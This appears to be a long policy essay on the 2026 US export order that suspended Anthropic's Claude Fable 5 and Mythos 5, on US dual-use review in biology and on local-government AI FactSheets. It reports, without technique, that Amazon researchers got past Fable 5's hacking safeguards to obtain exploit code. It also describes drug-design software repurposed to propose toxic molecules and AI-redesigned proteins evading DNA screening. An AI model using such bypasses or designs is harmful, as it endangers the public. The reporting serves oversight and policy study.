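On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models for all customers that evening. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. Officials were worried about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had already publicised this ability, and the government had helped test the safeguards around it.

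### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for defenders that began with Mythos Preview.

The letter arrived on Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could exclude foreigners only by excluding everyone. The Commerce Department seems to have intended this. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street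 Journal account of a call that evening between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei said that the company would not be able to have the model out.

Lutnick sent two more letters. The first, dated June 26, came two weeks after the original order, although Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the interval as one week. The second, dated June 30, ended the licence requirement after 18 days.

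| Date | Event | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals | None | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts named organisations, for Mythos 5 only | None | The named organisations, once Anthropic reconnects them |
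| June 30 | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models | None until the next day | A set of US organisations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The general public | A set of US organisations, with more partners to follow |

The June 26 exemption also covered foreign employees of the named organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could name the organisations that would use it.

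### What set off the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. S&P Global (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the safeguards with the White House. The press accounts that thezvi collects conflict on whether Jassy spoke about Fable 5 or only about advanced models in general. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency also had concerns.

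Officials blamed Anthropic's response. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites one official who said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had been unwilling to address the problem.

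Anthropic described a more cooperative history. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Both sides could be right if the officials meant Anthropic's conduct on June 12, after they learned of Amazon's finding, and the company meant the weeks before launch.

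Anthropic also disputed that the finding was serious, calling the vulnerabilities minor and saying that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same ones, and that all eight of the other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* put the number at over 120.

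Those comparisons show that Amazon's researchers could have got elsewhere everything they got from Fable 5, but not what a more determined attacker could have got by the same route, which is the elicitation gap again. thezvi, who thinks the order was absurd, suggests settling this by testing whether someone using the bypass can exploit a real, unrepaired flaw with Fable 5, choosing a flaw that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot. Anthropic wrote that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the tests it described only repeated the tasks in Amazon's report.

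### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One of them, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS send an is-informed letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user", such as a foreign army's spy agency, in certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela.

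*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Cyber Security News, reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to send the models out of the United States, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to a foreign person on American soil. The law treats the last of these as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export, so the rule covered Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

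### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Customers of Fable 5 send questions to a server and get answers back, but they never receive the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

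*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers a possible reply from Commerce that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could use distillation, training its own model on Fable 5's answers. The essay responds that the regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a controlled release.

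The comparison is less convincing if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories distil its models. Still, Commerce would be asking a court to accept a reading that BIS's published opinions contradict. Commerce's position was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights, since access to weights probably counts as a release.

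The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, under which a single answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the June 12 letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such item.

### Every country, and no interagency review

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the licence requirement applied to "any destination worldwide", so a programmer in Toronto lost access on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. According to a report thezvi quotes, Britain asked for an exemption and the administration refused. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreign person for that reason.

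Commerce could argue that a spy agency would sign up through a front company in a friendly country, much as Russia obtains Western components through distributors. That is a fair practical point, but it applies to almost any product sold online, so accepting it would leave the regulation's list of countries with very little meaning.

Critics also objected to how quickly and privately Commerce had acted. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but that BIS does not have to consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter.

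This answer fits section 744.22 better than the other legal ground. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick whether he had followed section 4817. They wrote that the section requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler's explanation of how is-informed letters work does not answer their question.

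Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. If so, it is hard to see why one repair made the model acceptable, unless the promises Anthropic made at the same time mattered more than the repair.

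Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk. Just Security notes that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models, and that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons. Without those reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a justified emergency measure or a pretext, since Commerce could have sent the same letter out of a genuine fear of misuse.

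### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue. thezvi thought the company would probably win in court but that suing would mostly end its chance of a political settlement. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a startup whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to building and running its platform. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion's developers who work remotely from Canada also lost access to the model. Legion told the court that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences".

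Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law, and that no existing control classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It also argued that the model's output is informational material, which Congress has exempted from some trade restrictions. It asked the judge to strike down the order. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that Legion also asked the judge to restore its access in the meantime so that its business would survive.

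Commerce withdrew the order one week later, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Legion then had what it had asked the court to restore. Federal courts usually dismiss a case once nothing remains to decide, although a plaintiff can try to avoid dismissal by showing that the government may repeat the action. No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### The price of lifting it

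Lutnick based the June 30 decision on a new evaluation of the risks and on three commitments from Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane, the company promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with officials on protocols and standards for both its existing models and later ones, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define what would count as a failure, and Anthropic has no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

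Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company promised designated government partners expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them.

By early December 2026, no second is-informed letter about an AI model had become public. BIS does not publish these letters, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. Commerce's main public move on AI exports that autumn concerned hardware. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule on chips for third-party data centres.

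The power may have influenced companies without another letter. On June 26, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and calls the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to other developers. OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so it is unclear how much the threat mattered. But Kessler also linked the action to other companies' compliance when he told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June 2 executive order.

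### What the buyers knew and what they lost

Anthropic had found the hacking ability in Mythos Preview and publicised it in April. When it launched Fable 5, it also warned that someone would probably find a broad way around the safeguards eventually. Customers who read the announcement therefore knew that the underlying model was dangerous and that its safeguards were imperfect. They did not know about the weakness Amazon had found or the government's alarm about it.

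Customers were among the last to learn of the problem. Amazon's researchers knew first, then the government. Anthropic received a letter without specific details and, by its own account, only verbal evidence at first. Customers learned of it from Anthropic's public statement, as they lost access to the product. Because the government had not published its order, they could read the text only after Bloomberg published it on June 16.

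It was also unclear how serious a report like Amazon's had to be before anyone should act on it. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each bypass on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point. Anthropic is not a neutral author of such a scale, having just lost its best product for 18 days, but a shared scale would at least have given it and Commerce specific criteria to discuss.

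The order may also discourage disclosure. Anthropic had published far more about its models' hacking ability than any rule required, which gave BIS part of its factual basis for acting. A developer that had measured less, or kept its results private, would have been harder to accuse. Researchers who find a weakness may also hesitate to report it if every customer could lose access to the product as a result.

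For organisations that had built on Fable 5, the main problem was the lack of time. If the integrator had moved the city's permit assistant to the new model on June 10, the assistant would have stopped working that Friday evening. The city could not have kept it running by promising to exclude foreign nationals, because anyone can ask a question on the city's website and the buildings department does not check citizenship. The integrator could have switched to Opus 4.8, since the order did not apply to Anthropic's other models, but the city would then have started the weekend with an assistant that nobody had tested with its records.

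Mythos 5 users had fewer alternatives, because they had received it for work that weaker models did less well. Many were looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers did, and they lost at least two weeks. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Most contracts did not anticipate this kind of outage. Spencer Fane observes that 18 days is longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that may let a customer terminate. The firm advises buyers to settle in advance who pays when a government action removes a model, and how quickly the supplier must provide a substitute. It also suggests having the seller declare that no export action is pending or threatened, and promise to report one promptly. Anthropic could probably have signed that declaration honestly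 on June 11, and prompt notice the next day would have given the customer a couple of hours, so a tested substitute would have helped the customer more.

Fable 5 was also a slightly different product when it returned. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told users when this happened. A city using Fable 5 to answer residents' questions about fences would rarely have noticed, but a software company might have found Opus 4.8 doing part of its work.

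Some buyers looked for suppliers whose service the US government could not cut off. The security expert Alex Stamos, whom thezvi quotes from The Verge, said that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US firms and setting up open-weight models. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it even if the government orders the developer to suspend access, but it has to supply its own safeguards.

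## Review of dual-use research in biology

The Commerce Department acted on Fable 5 three days after the model went on sale. In biology, the US government has tried to catch dangerous results earlier, by having scientists look for them before an experiment begins and while it runs. The rules cover dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. A project with a harmless aim can produce such results, as Australian scientists discovered in 2001.

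### From mousepox to bird flu

According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that the new version killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might make a human virus that could defeat a vaccine. *Dual-use decision making* traces policymakers' awareness of the problem to this study.

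Nobody debated the danger until the experiment was over, so the scientists could only decide whether to publish. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Publishing would warn that group, but it would also inform anyone who wanted such a virus. A developer that discovers an unexpected ability in a model has the same difficulty in deciding whether to disclose it.

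Later in 2001, somebody posted anthrax to US senators and journalists, killing five people. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, responded in 2004 with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after its committee's chair. It recommended that scientists review seven kinds of experiment before starting them. The government set up an advisory board on biosecurity. According to Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, dual use was otherwise largely ignored until a dispute over H5N1 bird flu.

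In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of H5N1 that spread more easily. Unlike the Australians, they had sought this result, because they wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, but the public argument about the risks began only when the papers were ready to publish.

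In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, it recommended publishing both papers in full. The board voted unanimously for publishing the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for publishing the Rotterdam paper. Both appeared within three months.

### How lists set the scope

The US government issued its first policy on such research in the same month as the board's second decision. The 2012 policy covered only projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or a vaccine less effective. It required funding agencies to check the projects they funded for such research. A second policy, which the Federal Register (2014) describes as complementing the first, added review by the universities and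 other institutions that received the funding.

The policy's two short lists let researchers tell quickly whether a project was covered. But mousepox was not among the 15 listed agents, so if an American laboratory had repeated the Australian study in 2015, the policy would not have required a review, even though the study's outcome was on the other list.

In 2024 the government merged these policies with its 2017 rules on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, as NIH explained to its grantees. The new policy covered nine outcomes and many more agents, and put potential pandemic pathogens in a separate category with stricter review. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the work needing review and adds substantial burdens for researchers and committees.

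The wider rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order to replace them and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent new properties that make it more dangerous. Under the order, according to an NIH notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH would end support for such research in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, suspend it elsewhere, and have all its grantees review their ongoing work.

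The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on July 20, 2026. It drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent, much as a catch-all export control applies to unlisted items. It keeps a list of seven outcomes, but an outcome counts only if it could also have serious consequences for society.

| Policy | Agents covered | Outcomes listed | What happens to covered research |
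|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 agents and toxins | 7 | Review and a plan to reduce the risks |
| 2024 | A much longer list | 9, plus a category for potential pandemic pathogens | Review, stricter for the pandemic category |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | 7 | No federal funding if it meets the definition; independent review if it might |

By December 2026 the new policy had replaced the old ones, but much of what was needed to carry it out was still missing. One passage of the policy gave funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, a deadline that passed on November 17, while another allows 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes updated in mid-November, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance. Research that NIH had already flagged stays on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping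 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### From the first form to the surprise result

Suppose a university team wants federal money to study a bacterium that makes cattle ill. Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher first compares the plan with the seven outcomes and states in writing whether the work meets or might meet the definition of dangerous research. A university official certifies that the application is truthful.

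If the researcher thinks the work might qualify, a university committee gets involved before the application is submitted. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. The researcher and the committee together write a first analysis of risks and benefits.

The funding agency then checks the researcher's answer, even if it was no. If the agency is considering funding a project that might qualify, it requests a full assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan lists changes to the experiment that would prevent a dangerous outcome, and safeguards such as restricted access to the laboratory and advance notice to journals. An independent government body reviews these documents, within 90 days where practicable, and makes a recommendation to the agency. If the agency funds the work, the university committee checks at least once a year that the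 team is following the plan.

This procedure depends on what experts can foresee. The policy treats an outcome as potential if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. If the cattle team's experts think a vaccine-resistant strain is highly unlikely, the researcher can honestly answer no, and the work can go ahead without independent review.

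If the strain appears anyway, the researcher must stop as soon as the work may meet the definition, and inform the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. An accidental result can count because the definition covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

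This second duty would probably have been necessary in the Australian case. It would have required the team to report the dead mice well before submitting the paper to a journal, while the government could still influence what they did next.

This duty is also stronger than a duty only to disclose, because researchers can be penalised for failing to recognise a result, even if they did not understand the data. But the government no longer funds research that meets the definition, so an honest report may end the project. Researchers therefore have a reason to describe an ambiguous result as harmless, or to skip the follow-up experiment that would show whether it is.

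### How well review works

Few figures exist on how well the system works. The health department's panel on potential pandemic pathogens, which began work under the 2017 rules, is known to have reviewed only three projects in its first five years. That could mean that such research is rare, or that agencies seldom referred it to the panel.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the 2025 order paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen. If the critics are right, many of the 40 were false alarms. But nobody has published an independent assessment of the same projects, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

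Reviewers also disagree about individual cases. The experts on the advisory board split 12 to 6 after reading the same manuscript and spending months on the question. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in 2015 that the dual-use label had failed in its purpose of clearly identifying research that needs extra scrutiny.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because a wrongly cleared project looks the same as a harmless one until somebody publishes it. The new independent body may audit up to 25% of researchers' negative answers each year. If it picks them at random, a wrong answer has at most a one in four chance of being selected in a given year, and the auditors still have to notice the mistake. These audits could provide the first estimate of how often researchers overlook a danger, but the policy requires the body to publish only its recommendations, so the public may never see it.

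Some critics think that review covers too little. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* points out that the government now pays for less than half of life-science research. It gives the example of a US pharmaceutical company that funded the construction of infectious horsepox, another relative of smallpox. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that take federal money must also look for dangerous research among their privately funded projects and report it once a year. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight.

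Others think review obstructs useful work. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warned that shutting down the broad categories of research in the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

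The two complaints are compatible, since a vague rule can stop a harmless study at a cautious university and allow a dangerous one at a careless university. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. When the government dropped the list of agents, it closed the gap that would have left out mousepox research, but it also removed a quick way to tell whether a study was covered.

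### A drug company reverses its software

All these policies depend on somebody seeing a reason to ask about misuse. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines, had never seen one. Then the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to speak about how such AI could be misused.

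Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the account that the company's researchers and two security experts published in 2022, with Fabio Urbina as first author. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. Their software proposed new molecules and scored them on their predicted effects. Normally it rewarded medical benefit and penalised toxicity. For the talk, the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity as well.

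In under six hours, the model produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than those weapons. Urbina told Scientific American that the work was no different from what the company had done before to find drugs (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*).

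The dangerous ability came from a safety feature. Software that avoids poisonous molecules has to predict which molecules are poisonous, and someone can use the same predictions to look for them. A customer reading a brochure would see toxicity prediction only as a reason to trust the product. In the terms used for the permit assistant, the ability was unknown but findable by testing, and the company tested for it only after an outsider's question.

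No one had asked that question in an earlier review, partly because the researchers worked on computers and associated the danger with laboratories that handle germs or toxic chemicals. Federal grants from the NIH supported the company's software, but the federal dual-use policies at the time covered 15 biological agents and toxins, and a program for designing medicines involved none of them.

The 2026 policy would probably not have covered the experiment either. It concerns biological agents, whereas the experiment involved synthetic chemicals, and it does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. It does apply to plans to make a dangerous biological agent designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will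 convene a group to monitor developments in computational research. Ekins has since called for oversight of computational research that others could misuse, with an assessment of risks and benefits before the work starts.

### Why a predicted molecule is not a weapon

The 40,000 molecules existed only as computer files. A model had estimated their toxicity, and such estimates can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those in its training data. The results included known chemical weapons, which suggests that the predictions contained real information but does not show how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted. The researchers decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules.

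Most of the work remains after a correct prediction, because someone would still have to make the substance in quantity and turn it into something usable without being caught or poisoned. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up the process.

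Both points are reasonable. The experiment measured one step of a long process, much as a test on isolated hacking puzzles measures one part of an attack. It shows that the software made it easy to propose candidates, which may matter little if most people fail at the later steps. Anyone who reports such a result to a buyer or a government should therefore specify which step the test covered.

The researchers withheld details of the method, and the Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details. According to Ekins, this took five months, and the journal then accidentally released the paper before telling the researchers. He still asks whether they should have published it at all.

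### Checking the order for DNA

Biology has a convenient checkpoint between a design and a dangerous agent, because many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. These suppliers can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that private organisations started acting against misuse after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. By the mid-2000s, these organisations had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

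AI has made this check harder. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, published a test of screening software in *Science*. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that the new versions might work the same way but have different sequences. The software missed many of them. The researchers told its makers and the government before publishing, and after an update the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. As in the drug company's experiment, nobody made the molecules, so the researchers could only predict which ones would work.

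This disclosure was better organised than those of the mousepox and H5N1 papers, because the people who could repair the weakness heard about it first. Anthropic took a similar approach to most of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. The approach works when the weakness can be repaired and the people who can repair it are known. It would not have worked for the mousepox paper in 2001, because nobody could have updated the world's smallpox vaccines in the months before publication.

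US rules on screening have changed several times since. A White House framework issued in April 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

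The White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main improvement: the National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify screening programs and try to defeat them, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers' assurances. Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities, and laboratory machines that make DNA must refuse jobs that a verified program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

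Federally funded buyers must use approved DNA suppliers from July 13, 2027, and approved suppliers of DNA synthesis machines from October 11. NTI objects that private buyers can still use unapproved suppliers. DNA screening would also have done nothing about the drug company's molecules, which are not made from DNA.

### What a city could borrow

A city buying the permit assistant could borrow the idea of a list of outcomes. It can name results it wants to prevent, such as exposing residents' records in bulk, forging official documents or breaking into other systems, even though it cannot list every task the assistant might perform. The integrator would have to state in writing whether the assistant could produce any of these results. Someone who knows both the permit records and how burglars work would probably think of the list of empty houses at this stage, before the city signed anything.

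Such a review would miss abilities that no one expects, including those that appear in a later version of the model. No form filled in before training would have shown how good Mythos Preview would be at hacking. For these abilities, the city needs a continuing duty, like the biologists' 24-hour rule, that requires the seller to stop the affected use and report as soon as it sees that one of the listed results may be possible.

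At a university, these duties fall to a committee independent of the project and a funder that can withhold money and bar the researcher from future grants. A small software firm usually has neither. The city could take on part of the funder's role because it pays the bill, and could ask its own security staff to act as the committee. But its fee is a tiny part of the developer's income, so it has little influence over the developer, which is the company most likely to find a new ability.

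A biologist is also usually the first to see an unexpected result, because it happens in the laboratory. With an AI product, the first person to notice could be a researcher at the developer, another customer or a resident who asks it unusual questions. The integrator may hear of the finding months later or never, so it would need the developer to promise to pass on such findings, and the city would need an address where residents can report theirs.

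The city should also avoid punishing honest reports. If the integrator finds that the assistant can list empty houses, the contract could let the integrator switch off the connection to the records, repair it and keep being paid for answering questions about fences. If a first report ended the contract, the integrator would have the same reason to stay quiet as a biologist whose project depends on an ambiguous result.

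## The questionnaire US local governments put to AI sellers

Many US local governments already have a form for questioning AI sellers, the AI FactSheet. A city that wants the integrator to state in writing what its permit assistant could do can start from this form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies led by the City of San José, published it in March 2024. Its 23 open questions cover a product's purpose, training, testing and limits, but not what else the product can do.

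### How the form came about

The GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* recounts that in 2023, companies hesitated to answer San José's questions about privacy and their use of data. Staff in other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November to start working together. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) reports that members struggled to get sellers to complete the FactSheet when each asked alone, but did better as a group. The coalition keeps completed forms in a shared registry, which saves sellers from answering every city separately and gives small companies some free publicity.

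No law requires sellers to submit a FactSheet, but the GovAI Coalition encourages it and has asked companies joining its registry to pledge to complete one for each AI system they intend to sell to government. Kuehnert and colleagues report that submitting the form has in practice become a first requirement for sellers who want to join the coalition or sell to its members. Sellers can still decide how much to say, and the coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, not that the answers are accurate.

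It is unclear how many agencies rely on the form. Kuehnert and colleagues say more than 300 public bodies use it, but their source, Sharma and Adler, counted coalition members. By August 2025 membership had passed 850, according to slides from the GovAI Coalition (2025), while the registry held a little over 50 FactSheets.

### What the form asks

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* begins with what the product does and why. A seller whose product performs several functions has to list each one, along with any settings the customer can change. Other questions cover the intended domain, the inputs and outputs, the general type of model, and whether customers can decline an update. The testing questions cover the data the seller used and the conditions under which it tested the system. Under "Poor Conditions", the seller describes when the model performs badly, its limitations,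 and the kinds of errors it can make.

These are sensible questions about whether a product does its job. But the permit assistant has not performed badly or made an error if it compiles an accurate list of empty houses for a burglar. Nothing in the wording would prompt an integrator to disclose this ability, though a candid one could mention it under functions, limitations or test conditions.

The form suits simpler products. The first version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a worked example borrowed from IBM, whose own factsheets inspired the form. The product in the example takes a ten-second sound clip and returns the five most likely labels for it, with probabilities. Those inputs and outputs describe nearly everything the product can do. The integrator of the permit assistant would list text as both the input and the output, a description that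 covers a forged letter from an inspector as well as advice about a fence.

Making the answers compulsory would not solve this problem. Bidders to California's state government risk disqualification if they leave out information requested in the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). This form improves on the coalition's by requiring the name and owner of every model in the product. But its questions also cover only use cases and the intended domain, so a bidder could answer them all fully without mentioning an unintended capability.

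### What 39 sellers wrote

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that sellers had completed by October 2025, including some that are not public. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, then settled their disagreements. A score of one meant little or no relevant information, two meant partial information, and three meant specific, substantive disclosure.

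Sellers did best on use and context, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. They could explain that a tool was for reviewing permits or detecting run-down buildings. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 10 got the middle one. One seller wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Sellers often left the governance questions blank, gave broken links or said their processes were still in progress.

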